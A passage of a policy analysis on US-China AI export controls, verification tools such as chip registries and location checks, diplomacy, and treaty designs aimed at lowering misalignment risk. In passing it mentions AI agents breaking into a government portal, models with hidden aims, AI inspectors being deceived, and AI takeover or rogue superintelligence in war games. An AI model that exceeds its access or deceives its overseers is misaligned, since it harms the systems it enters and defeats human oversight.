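This is the main reason Marsh is unsure whether controls help or harm. Marsh thinks that improving America's ability to race could bring China into negotiations if the United States wants a deal and China is stalling. If both already want a deal, making the race less dangerous could shrink the range of terms both would accept, making agreement less likely. And if China is pushing for a deal that the United States doesn't want, a stronger American position could make the United States even less interested. Measuring China's loss of compute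 more precisely would not show whether controls help, because a large loss might persuade China to negotiate or persuade the United States that it doesn't need to.

In 2026, the American government seems less willing than China's to make a deal on AI. President Trump dismissed September's calls for a slowdown as part of a "SICK conspiracy". At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, he said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xi Jinping has called for a global framework for governing AI. If these positions are sincere, tighter export controls strengthen the United States, the side with less interest in a deal.

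The two governments' stated positions on AI may not be sincere or stable. Xi gives up nothing by calling for global governance, so his call is weak evidence that China would accept limits on its own developers or let inspectors into its data centres. Trump also said after meeting Xi in Shenzhen that they both want regulations on AI. A crisis could quickly change which government is the reluctant one.

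### Would China accept second place?

Some opponents of export controls want a worldwide pause on AI development and think the controls make a pause harder to achieve. They argue that China will not accept a permanently inferior position in AI, any more than the United States would. In China's official history, foreign powers exploited the country for a century because it was technologically backward, and the Communist Party's purpose is to prevent this from happening again. China has also caught up in many industries since 1990, so its leaders have little reason to think they must accept second place.

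If this is right, the only realistic agreement is one that caps both countries' AI capabilities at the same level. While China is behind, an equal cap would require the United States to stop and let China catch up. The longer its lead, the more the United States gives up by stopping. Strict enforcement of export controls could add roughly three to six months to a lead of about six months, which would increase what the United States gives up by half or even double it.

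In the bargaining model, export controls could make a deal impossible. Suppose China rejects any share below 50, however badly it would do in a race. Before the controls, the United States needs at least 40, which leaves a range of 10 for a deal. After the controls, the United States needs at least 55, so the two minimums add up to 105, more than the 100 available.

History partly supports the argument. The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to limit their long-range nuclear missiles in 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. But in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan accepted three tons of battleships for every five that the United States and Britain each kept. Japanese nationalists resented the ratio, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty. A government can evidently accept a weaker position for a time. An AI agreement that lasted as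 long as the naval one would cover the period that worries most people who expect AGI soon, but China might use those years to prepare to leave.

Anthropic, by contrast, describes two scenarios for 2028 and considers successful engagement with China on AI safety more likely in the one where the United States has defended its compute advantage. This is plausible if the Chinese government has more to gain from cooperating when it expects to lose a race, and if the American government is less afraid of sharing safety research when it feels secure.

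The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a country can engage on safety without accepting a limit on capabilities. If China were far behind, it might exchange testing methods with the United States but still refuse any limit that kept it in second place. Anthropic's argument also depends on AGI arriving soon. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* describes the expectation of transformative AI within two years as one of the Anthropic paper's unfounded assumptions. If AGI takes longer, China will have time to make more of its own chips, and access to American chips will be less useful as a bargaining tool. A commenter on poppinfresh's post predicted in 2022 that a less dependent China would be harder to press for safety standards.

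### Two tests in 2026

During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China launched a dialogue on AI risks and a channel for reporting AI incidents, while most of the export controls were still in place. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that the American side had refused to discuss controls related to national security in that week's trade talks. The controls were also absent from China's list of the summit's results.

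Both sides can cite this as support. The United States had the large compute advantage that Anthropic recommends, and China entered talks. But Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Korea Times that the biggest change since the Biden years was China's growing confidence in its own chip industry. His account suggests that China was willing to talk because the controls worried it less, which fits better with the view that cooperation is easier between equals.

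Most of the controls in force in September were also old. Triolo warned at the time that Chinese officials would treat any new controls as a violation of the trade truce Trump and Xi reached in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, and would retaliate strongly. The November restrictions on renting chips overseas tested that prediction. The Commerce Department released them on November 16 and they took effect on November 19, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the same day.

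China's commerce ministry had already threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The ministry said the rule departed from what the two leaders had agreed. The Business Times describes a tacit bargain behind the truce, in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions and Beijing kept exporting critical minerals. The Trump administration presented the rule as closing loopholes in existing controls rather than adding new ones, and analysts expected the consequences to depend on whether Beijing accepted that distinction.

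In December 2024, after the Biden administration expanded its chip controls, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in semiconductors and military equipment. It suspended the ban after the Busan meeting. China could have retaliated simply by letting the suspension expire on November 27, 2026. Instead, it extended the suspension to January 27, 2027, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

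The Shenzhen meeting was friendly too. According to the Chinese account in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, both sides pledged to cooperate more on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterward that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decisions that AI makes (Mint, *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*), but no written statement from the meeting includes that agreement.

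By early December China had not announced any measure in response to the chip rule. It announced export controls on legged robots on November 30, but The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) treats these as a response to July's American restrictions on foreign robots. Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026) gives the official reasons as national security and non-proliferation. Relations also got worse in other ways. Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods and warned American companies about doing business in China. Beijing accused Washington of smearing China and called the chip rule "economic coercion", according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*.

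Several possible explanations for China's restraint have little to do with AI. Xi wants stable relations before a Communist Party leadership congress in 2027. Trump had also just pressed Nvidia to reinstate Jensen Huang, an opponent of the controls who had resigned over an affair with a suspected Chinese spy. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, told The Straits Times that Beijing was being patient and its response would depend on how much the rule hurt Chinese companies (*China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*, 2026). Much of that harm is still to come, because some data centre operators have until February to get permission to keep serving Chinese customers. The trade truce expires on January 10.

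The two episodes are good evidence against the claim that China will refuse to discuss AI risks while the controls last. For example, if events had a 10% chance of going this way given that the claim is true, and a 60% chance given that it is false, the evidence would count six to one against it. But talking commits China to little, and China would probably have acted the same way in 2026 whether or not the controls will one day stop it from accepting limits and inspections. The episodes are therefore almost no evidence about a binding agreement, which matters more for misalignment than talks do.

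They also can't show what would have happened without the controls. If the Chinese demand at Geneva was the main obstacle in 2024, the controls may have delayed the dialogue by more than two years.

### Chips that are harder to count

According to Marsh, a deal to limit AI training could collapse if one side suspects the other of having undisclosed chips, perhaps in a secret data centre, or of using its declared chips to train models beyond the agreed limits. Export controls directly affect the first suspicion because they give buyers a reason to hide chips.

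When Nvidia sells chips legally, it records what it sold and to whom. Smugglers falsify those records, and the final owner has a strong incentive not to disclose the chips. Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips is so wide that an inspector verifying a Chinese declaration would start with an uncertainty of more than a million H100-equivalents. If China hid only 5% of the central estimate of 660,000, it would have 33,000 undeclared, which is on the scale that frontier training requires.

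Chips made in China would be similarly hard to count. American intelligence agencies would have to infer the number from what they know about factories, yields and memory supplies. Such estimates can be badly wrong. For example, estimates of Huawei's production in 2025 differed by a factor of two.

China could have more hidden chips under export controls than without them, even though it would have far fewer chips in total. Suppose that without controls China bought three million chips legally and inspectors failed to trace 2% of them, leaving 60,000 hidden. If it smuggled 660,000 under controls and inspectors failed to trace half, 330,000 would be hidden. The percentages are invented, but smuggled chips are very likely much harder to trace than legal ones.

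A stronger reply is that China would be making its own chips anyway, so the controls cause only part of that problem, and equipment controls even reduce it. The harm comes from chip controls, and restrictions on rentals could add to it. A chip that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia is in a commercial data centre whose owner records who uses it. If the November rule leads small operators to smuggle their chips into China, inspectors will no longer be able to find those chips easily.

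Controls could also be designed to make counting easier. Marsh is more enthusiastic about allowing exports of chips with built-in verification, such as hardware that can prove a chip's location. Chinese companies would then get better chips by accepting the monitoring that an agreement would need later, and manufacturers would have a reason to develop the technology. But Beijing may have little interest in chips that report their location to Americans, since it has capped purchases of the H200, which needs no such monitoring.

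### Retaliation and war

China's minerals ban shows that export controls can provoke retaliation, even though Beijing held back in November. China has plenty of leverage because it produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium and about 80% of its natural graphite. Its export restrictions helped push Washington to back down in the 2025 trade war. New decrees also let the Chinese government seize the Chinese assets of multinationals that comply with certain foreign export controls, according to The Straits Times' *US warns on rising risks as China rules target supply chains*.

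The effect on misalignment risk is less clear than the economic effect. A shortage of materials for making chips could slow AI development everywhere, which might give safety researchers more time. But a cycle of sanctions could end the AI dialogue just as it is getting started. Washington might also be pressured into dropping its controls in exchange for minerals, when it could have traded those controls for Chinese concessions on AI.

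War would be far worse, and Poppinfresh's post gives one reason controls might make it more likely and one reason they might make it less likely. Controls could make the American and Chinese economies less dependent on each other in critical industries, which would leave each country with less to lose from fighting. For example, China would lose less from a war that destroyed Taiwan's chip factories if the United States had already cut it off from their best products. But wars may be most likely when a rising country is about to overtake a leading one, and controls could postpone that moment.

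Research on whether trade prevents war is mixed. John Oneal and Bruce Russett found in 1997 that, from 1950 to 1985, pairs of countries whose trade was large relative to their economies had fewer military disputes. Katherine Barbieri had found that, from 1870 to 1938, heavy interdependence made disputes more likely, although it had little effect on outright war. Dale Copeland argues that expectations about future trade matter more than its current level. A country that depends on imports and expects to keep getting them has a strong reason for peace, while one that expects to lose them may decide to fight while it still can. The standard example is Japan, which attacked the United States in December 1941, months after losing access to American oil.

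By Copeland's reasoning, the most dangerous export control would cut China off from something it needs and cannot replace. Advanced chips are not yet as vital as oil, because most of the Chinese economy can run without them and China is building substitutes. They could become more like oil if both governments decided that AGI was close and that compute would determine who got it. Triolo fears that Beijing might act against Taiwan, when it otherwise would not, if it believed that American companies were nearing AGI with chips made there. Either country might also consider attacking the other's data centres.

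Export controls cause only part of this danger. China would have reason to fear an American AGI even if it could buy every chip it wanted, and its fear would probably be greatest if it also believed it could not catch up. Ian Bremmer of GZERO Media thinks even a new cold war over AI is unlikely, because the two economies still depend on each other and the 2025 trade war showed how quickly such a conflict hurts both.

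Export controls could also weaken deterrence. Governments usually reserve harsh trade restrictions for countries that have attacked their neighbours or otherwise become outcasts. If China faces some of these restrictions while at peace, it has less to lose by going to war. The effect is probably small, since chip controls cover only a small part of China's trade and the sanctions that would follow an invasion could cover most of it.

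Even a small increase in the chance of war matters, though mostly for reasons other than misalignment. Suppose controls raise the chance of a war between the United States and China by 0.2 percentage points a year for ten years, about two points in total, and that such a war would raise the risk of a misalignment catastrophe by ten percentage points. The controls would then add 0.2 points to misalignment risk. The two-point increase in the chance of war would be a much larger harm, and a government would have to count it separately.

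### What lifting the controls would undo

Some of these harms would end soon after the United States lifted the controls, but others would last for years.

| Harm | Would lifting the controls undo it? |
|---|---|
| Lost trust | Partly; Beijing would still suspect that a later president might restore them |
| Smaller bargaining range | Mostly, though American companies would keep any lead they had already gained |
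| Smuggled chips | No; new smuggling would fall, but chips already in China would stay hidden until they became obsolete |
| A larger Chinese chip industry | No |
| Retaliation | Partly; China can suspend its bans quickly but tends to keep the licensing rules behind them |
| War | No |

The H200 is the best evidence on reversibility, because the Chinese market did not go back to the way it was after Washington allowed sales of the chip. After the policy change, the research firm TrendForce projected that foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market would fall from 34% in 2025 to 21% in 2026. Bessent said in November that there had been a "paucity" of Chinese orders.

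Some retaliatory restrictions also remain after others are suspended. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA that the suspension of China's minerals ban covers only restrictions aimed specifically at the United States. China's general licensing requirements and its ban on exports to the US military are still in place.

Lifting the existing controls would therefore recover less than their critics might hope, and it would give China more compute. If Washington lifts them without asking for anything in return, it also gives up a concession it could have offered in negotiations. By contrast, most of the harm that new controls would do has not happened yet. Someone who thinks the original controls were a mistake could reasonably oppose tightening them further but still want to keep the current ones until China offers something in return.

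## Diplomacy and preparation for a verifiable agreement

Governments can take many steps towards an AI agreement before anyone agrees to slow down. They can hold official and unofficial talks, write shared guidelines on risk, tell each other about new models, and build the tools that inspectors would need. These steps bind nobody, so they reduce misalignment risk mainly through what they make possible later. This works only if talks change what governments do, engineers finish the tools in time, and the preparation doesn't provoke a rival or commit a government to a bad deal. So far the talks have produced a channel for reporting incidents but no limits, and most of the tools don't exist yet.

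### The case for keeping a deal possible

Marsh considers three options for whoever is ahead when AI starts to improve very quickly: handing control to a superhuman AI system, sabotaging rivals to gain time, or making a deal with them. Marsh thinks that handing over control would probably end in an AI takeover, and that sabotage would gain much less time than a deal and could start a world war. A government can still choose a deal at that point if it has prepared for one.

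Marsh claims this preparation has few bad side effects under any of Plans A to D. Plan A can't work without it. Under Plan B, it gives the United States a way to end the race without winning it. Governments play little part in Plans C and D, but a count of the world's chips would still be useful if an accident made governments step in.

The value of preparation depends on how likely both governments are to want a deal. Suppose there is a 15% chance that they will. If they do, suppose preparation raises the chance of concluding one from 20% to 60%, and an agreement lowers the risk of catastrophe by 20 percentage points. Preparation then lowers the overall risk by 1.2 points (0.15 × 0.4 × 20). If the chance that both want a deal is only 2%, the reduction is 0.16 points, which is still a large reduction for a research programme and some meetings.

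Marsh suggests starting with a narrow deal in which the United States and China keep each other informed about AI progress and check each other's large data centres, without limiting what either builds. The Institute for Progress wants the United States to use its dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification. It also proposes domestic guidelines under which a model that reaches a certain capability or level of risk would trigger a safeguard or a decision about its release.

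### Counting the chips

A chip registry lists the owner and location of each AI chip above some performance threshold. The Institute for Progress proposes that the US Commerce Department build one from chipmakers' sales records. Intelligence agencies could add what they learn from satellite images, infrared sensors and the supply chain. The two countries could later compare registries.

Inspectors would check a chip registry by taking the number of chips that factories have made, subtracting those that owners have declared or scrapped, and looking for the rest. This could expose a very large hidden stock, but it can't show what any chip is doing, and it works badly where outsiders can't measure a factory's output. Nvidia's output in 2026 is equivalent to about 23 million H100s, so even a 1% error would leave the equivalent of 230,000 H100s unaccounted for, several times what a frontier training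 run needs. Chinese inspectors would have as much reason to worry about this as American ones, since most of the world's compute is in the United States.

The registry is the closest to ready of all the tools because the American part needs no new technology. China's part is harder because Plan B includes sabotaging Chinese AI projects, and a government that expects sabotage will not want to reveal where its chips are. This weakens Marsh's claim that preparation has few side effects. As a partial solution, each side could hand over an encrypted list of its data centres and then unlock only the entries that inspectors pick, as researchers have proposed for nuclear warheads. Neither side could alter its list afterwards without being caught.

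### Checking where the chips are

A location check tests whether a chip is where its owner says it is. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within five milliseconds can't be much more than 500 kilometres away. If the server is in Singapore, that rules out mainland China. A slow reply proves little, because network congestion can make a nearby chip look distant.

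The location check can show that a chip has left an approved country, or at least that it has stopped responding, though an unresponsive chip may be broken or switched off. It misses Chinese-made chips, older chips without the feature, and any chip whose secret key someone has extracted. It also can't show who is using a chip remotely.

The technology for checking where chips are located is fairly mature. Nvidia announced optional location software for its newer chips in December 2025, and the Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would make location checks compulsory. The Institute for Progress supports the bill and argues that reliable checks would also let the United States export more chips to friendly countries. Location checks would therefore be useful even if the United States and China never reached an agreement.

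### Running models without training new ones

AI companies would lose their main source of revenue if the only way to prove that a data centre isn't training a model were to unplug it, and Marsh expects them to lobby hard against any deal that requires this. The alternative is to refit data centres for inference only, so that they can run models from an approved list but can't train new ones. Marsh wants public money to develop the equipment, trials in small American data centres, and a rule that new data centres must be quick to convert. A full programme would need a few thousand vetted installers and auditors.

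One approach is to slow the connections between groups of chips. In ordinary large-scale training, these groups keep exchanging updates to all the model's parameters. For a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, every exchange involves two terabytes. This normally takes seconds, but would take about four and a half hours if a group's only outside connection carried one gigabit per second. Sending text answers to a thousand users at once would use less than a hundredth of that connection's capacity.

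Developers could partly get around this. Some training methods exchange updates much less often, and much of the computing in reinforcement learning consists of a model attempting tasks, which looks like inference. An approved model could also do AI research and send out its ideas as text. The refit does nothing about an already approved model that has hidden aims.

Other checks could cover some of these gaps. The Institute for Progress describes four:

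| Method | How it would work | How a developer might cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Metering | Devices record signals such as power draw, from which inspectors infer the type of work | Make training use power in the same pattern as inference |
| Secure features in chips | The chip itself confirms facts about how its owner uses it | Tamper with the chip, or use older ones |
| Spot checks | An automatic system re-runs a small sample of jobs and compares the results | Leave jobs out of the records |
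| AI inspectors | A trusted AI system reads sensitive data, reports only whether the owner broke the rules, and wipes its memory | Deceive the inspector |

Spot checks need only a small sample. If inspectors re-run one job in a thousand at random, and a developer has disguised 5,000 forbidden jobs as permitted ones, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%. Spot checks could also catch reinforcement learning, because a model that is still learning would stop giving the same answers as the approved version. But they can't catch a job that the developer never recorded. To find unrecorded jobs, inspectors need meters to show whether supposedly idle chips are busy, and a registry to show that there are no other chips.

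Inference-only refitting is the furthest from ready. According to the Institute for Progress, most of the promising verification technologies are not yet working prototypes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) is more optimistic about the long run. It identified six largely independent approaches, three of which rely on people rather than hardware, for example through whistleblower programmes. But it too found that many of the technologies still had to be built or stress-tested.

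### Whether the tools can be ready in time

The Institute for Progress proposes a consortium of government and industry to speed up the work. It would lend researchers advanced hardware, which is a bottleneck because a single rack-scale system can cost over $3 million. It would also run a contest in which each team controls a small cluster of chips and signs mock agreements with the others. Teams would win prizes for breaking an agreement undetected or for proving that another team had broken one. The contest would provide much better evidence than a paper design, since any real agreement will give both sides a reason to cheat.

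There is little time to prepare. The institute reports that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect to fully automate AI research by 2028. The rapid growth in compute helps in one respect, because new chips soon outnumber old ones. If the world's compute doubles every year, a feature built into every new chip from the start of 2027 would cover three quarters of the world's compute by the start of 2029. But the older chips would still be enough for a secret project on today's scale.

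The institute's model is Project Vela, the American programme for detecting Soviet nuclear tests. It began in 1959, four years before the Partial Test Ban Treaty. That treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, partly because underground tests were hard to tell from earthquakes and the two sides could not agree on inspections.

The same could happen with AI. The institute thinks governments that wanted a reliable agreement today would probably need large-scale inspections or data centre shutdowns. It warns that without better tools, slowing AI development could in practice mean pausing it. People who want a complete halt have less reason to mind this, since it is easier to check that a data centre is off than what it is doing.

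### Talks between the United States and China

The US and China held their first AI dialogue of Trump's second term in September 2026, a few days before Xi's visit to Washington. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the dialogue took place within the regular trade consultations. This makes it easier to exchange a trade concession for one on AI, but also easier for a trade dispute to derail the AI talks.

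According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House described the dialogue as a way to exchange views on risks and benefits and said the next exchange would happen by November. The two sides chose November 27, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan's 聯合新聞網. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

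The most concrete result is the channel for reporting AI incidents. However, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that the two governments still had to settle its details when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. The channel could reduce risk even without a later agreement. OpenAI's agents have already broken into an Australian government portal. If an American company's agents did the same to a Chinese ministry, Beijing might take it for a deliberate American attack, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation.

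But calling in a crisis only helps if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two countries need to get into the habit of talking before an emergency.

Bessent also expects the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would address misalignment more directly, especially if it included tests for deception and sabotage. There is some precedent for talks leading to a modest commitment. In November 2024, six months after the Geneva meeting on AI safety, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government gave up anything it was known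 to want, so the agreement is weak evidence that talks can lead governments to accept limits they would rather avoid.

### The United Nations and the Manchester Compact

The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance brought all 193 member states to Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026, along with companies, academics and civil society groups. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that in the consultations beforehand, governments ranked building their own capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The United States took part only at working level, and its speaker emphasised adoption and economic growth. The General Assembly has authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

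The UN's 40-member scientific panel on AI, which has a three-year term, may be useful for a future agreement. The US and China are unlikely to accept each other's account of the risks, but both might accept the panel's. Its co-chairs thought that recommending policies would politicise the evidence, so they declined to do so.

China and the United States are also building their own groups of countries. Tanner and colleagues count 29 countries that have signed an agreement to set up China's World AI Cooperation Organization, and 34 that have joined the United States in a statement favouring a pro-growth approach to AI.

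Britain hopes to bring the United States and China, both G20 members, into one agreement. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". According to the Prime Minister's Office, it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Disclosure and independent checks would give governments practice at some of what verification requires. But the G20 works by consensus, and Trump opposes global regulation of AI, so any text he accepts is likely to be voluntary and vague.

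### Trading chips for verification

The United States could also ease its export controls in exchange for verification. It would license a fixed number of advanced chips for sale to China, and the buyers would register them and accept checks on their location and use. Further shipments would depend on the results. China would get better chips, and both countries would learn whether the checks work before relying on them in a larger agreement.

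The American lead could shrink only slightly. Suppose the extra chips raised China's compute by a fifth, cutting the American compute advantage from 6:1 to 5:1. In the simple model of the lead, this shortens the lead by just under a month if training compute grows 4.2-fold and efficiency triples each year, for a combined growth of 12.6-fold. Selling chips that can only run approved models would not entirely prevent this loss, because Chinese companies could serve their customers with the new chips and use the old ones for training.

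Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) questions whether chips give the United States this much leverage. It argues that smuggling, more efficient algorithms and the growing importance of putting AI to use make advanced chips less of a chokepoint. It also calls American policy erratic, since the Trump administration has relaxed some controls while Congress has tried to tighten them. Its argument applies to exchanging chips for verification, although the article doesn't discuss such a deal. China would be accepting inspections in return for access to chips that is losing value and that the next president could take away.

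China's weak demand for the H200 supports part of this, and Beijing also distrusts chip tracking. In July 2025, after American lawmakers proposed location checks, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20. Nvidia denied that the chip had any backdoors.

Rented computing power might be a better offer. Chinese developers want it. According to the White House, Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on some of Nvidia's best chips through a cloud service in Thailand. The November rule now restricts such rentals. If Washington allowed more of them in return for records of what Chinese companies train, the chips would stay where inspectors could find them, and the United States could cut off access if China broke the terms. Beijing would still have to accept that Americans could see some of its companies' work. The two governments would also have to discuss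 chips and AI risk together, which they avoided in September.

### How preparation could do harm

A government might use talks to gain time. Stalling matters less during preparation than during a slowdown, because nobody stops developing AI while the talks continue. The danger is that one side will delay other measures to protect the talks. The United States has not done so so far. It restricted overseas rentals three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

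Talks and inspections can also leak secrets. Sharing a test that gets instructions for a biological weapon out of a model teaches others how to get them. Governments could share their methods for detecting deception and keep the most dangerous tests to themselves. A device that monitors a data centre's work might also help a spy steal a model. The Institute for Progress therefore favours designs that keep sensitive data inside the building, and wants intelligence agencies to attack the prototypes before anyone relies on them.

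Preparing for an agreement can also provoke rivals. The institute wants American agencies to learn where rivals keep their compute and how they use it, partly through spying. The United States would need this information for either an agreement or a sabotage campaign, and China can't easily tell which one the United States is preparing for.

Governments could also misuse the tools at home. Whoever controls the list of approved models decides which companies can sell AI, and chips that can be restricted remotely could let a government cut off its opponents. Baker, Kulp and colleagues warn that verification needs safeguards against abuse and the concentration of power. A registry used only for counting poses much less of this risk than equipment that can block particular models, so the tools that would do the most to enforce an agreement also need the strictest oversight.

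Finally, talks can create a false sense of progress. Bessent called the Shenzhen understanding on military AI one of the main achievements of Trump's trip. But neither government has defined what counts as a major military action or, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, explained how anyone would monitor compliance. International efforts can also delay domestic ones. In September, a parliamentary committee called for a British AI bill, but according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first.

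## Binding international agreements to limit AI development

A binding agreement between the United States and China could lower misalignment risk more than any other policy option, because it could slow every frontier developer at once. It is also the hardest option to achieve, and if it collapsed after several years, the race that followed could be faster than the one it stopped. Any such agreement depends on four conditions: both governments come to prefer a deal, others detect cheating before the cheater benefits, limits on compute keep working as algorithms improve, and people use the extra time well.

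### A halt, a managed slowdown and a conditional treaty

The strictest detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a November 2025 draft by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The nonprofit's leaders argue that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would cause human extinction. The draft bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations that chips perform, and bans using more than 10²³ FLOP to further train an existing model. On-site American and Chinese inspectors must approve runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek's R1 model took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so new models would have to use less training computation than some that anyone could download in 2025. People could keep using existing models.

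The halt also prohibits research on more efficient training methods, on training spread across many small sites, and on better AI chips. Owners of more than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to move them to declared and monitored sites within 120 days. That deadline is optimistic, since the researchers expect the search for the smallest of these clusters to take up to two years.

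The AI Futures Project released *AI 2040: Plan A* on July 9, 2026, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In this scenario, the United States and China stop all new training while they declare their chips and negotiate. They then resume under a ceiling on what models can do, which both countries raise at the same rate. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the two countries pause again in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as capable as the best human experts. They spend the following years using those AIs to work on alignment. Companies must publish how they train their models but keep the models themselves private.

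A third design would let development continue under supervision. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a treaty with a compute threshold above which developers must pass audits of their models, information security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The earlier proposals they review set thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range that reflects how little is known about how much compute makes a model dangerous.

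| | MIRI's halt | Plan A | Conditional treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it forbids | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP; research on better training methods and chips | Models above a shared ceiling; secret AI research | Training above a compute threshold without passing audits |
| How it checks | Inspectors, chip registers, interviews with researchers | Audited data centres and published research | Audits of models, security and management |
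| How it enforces | Sanctions, then sabotage or military force | Destruction of new data centres if the deal fails | Safety institutes can pause development |
| When it ends | When alignment methods have worked reliably for years | Around 2040, or later if alignment is unsolved | No set date; each pause depends on the risks auditors find |

The conditional treaty depends most on tests. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that testing is an immature science, and they quote the UK's AI Security Institute as saying that tests cannot yet certify a system as safe. They also describe a disagreement among researchers about the burden of proof. Luca Righetti wants tests that would clearly persuade policymakers that a model is dangerous enough to justify a pause, while Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to provide positive evidence of safety. While tests are this weak, auditors who have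 to prove danger will rarely pause anything, but a treaty that requires developers to prove safety would come close to halting development.

### Would both governments want a deal?

MIRI's researchers concede that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, says in the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that he thinks Chinese leaders probably don't take loss of control very seriously and believe time is on their side. He expects them to prefer no deal while they hold both views. They might change their minds if more incidents like the attack on Hugging Face alarmed them, or if they concluded that America's compute would keep them behind until superintelligence arrived.

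Plan A makes a large concession to China by requiring companies to publish their methods, which gives up the United States' lead in algorithms but not its lead in compute. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the terms most likely to attract Beijing are also the most likely to repel Washington. But Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage as containment. Kokotajlo answers that negotiators can adjust the concessions until both sides accept. That works only if some terms are acceptable to both governments, and none will be if each insists on being ahead.

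The AI Futures Project has run about 100 war games in which participants play governments and AI companies. The United States and China agreed to shut down AI development in a fair number of them, but usually after a superintelligent AI had gone rogue. Players risk nothing by agreeing to a shutdown, so the games are weak evidence that real governments would agree to one. They are better evidence about timing, because players usually waited for a disaster even though they had good reason to act earlier.

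Governments can change course quickly. Kokotajlo points out that the Trump administration went from opposing nearly all AI regulation to using export controls to stop the deployment of a Claude model. But that order restrained one American company, while a treaty would require the United States and China to accept each other's inspectors.

### Breakout time

Breakout time is how long a country that breaks an agreement needs to build what the agreement forbids. The agreement deters cheating only if other countries can detect the violation and stop it within that time. For a single training run, the calculation is simple:

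Breakout time = FLOP required / (hidden chips × useful FLOP per chip per second)

MIRI's researchers assume that an H100 performs just under 10¹⁵ useful FLOP per second during training. Suppose that a dangerous model takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train with today's methods, a thousand times the halt's limit. This figure is invented, since nobody knows the real one. Suppose also that China has hidden 33,000 H100-equivalents, about 5% of its smuggled chips. The training run would take 354 days. If algorithms became six times more efficient over the next year, the same run would then take 59 days.

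| Hidden chips (H100-equivalents) | Today's methods | After a sixfold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,169 days | 195 days |
| 33,000 | 354 days | 59 days |
| 330,000 | 35 days | 6 days |

If foreign intelligence agencies had a 10% chance each month of discovering the hidden site, they would have a 71% chance of finding it during a 354-day run, but only an 18% chance during a 59-day run. Governments would then need time to act. The halt gives an accused country five days to explain itself and 24 hours to open a suspected site, which is fast by diplomatic standards. But sanctions take much longer to work, so a country that needed only two months could ignore them.

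A cheater could also benefit from waiting for algorithms to improve. With 33,000 chips, waiting six months would let the cheater finish about four weeks earlier than starting at once. The chips would also run for less than five months instead of nearly a year, so there would be less to detect.

### Can a limit on compute last?

A treaty can respond to better algorithms by lowering its thresholds, but this soon becomes intrusive. Under the halt, 16 unmonitored H100s would need two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit. After a sixfold improvement in algorithms, the same chips could train an equally capable model in four months. To keep the original level of protection, inspectors would have to track clusters of three chips, and a year later, single chips less than half as powerful as an H100.

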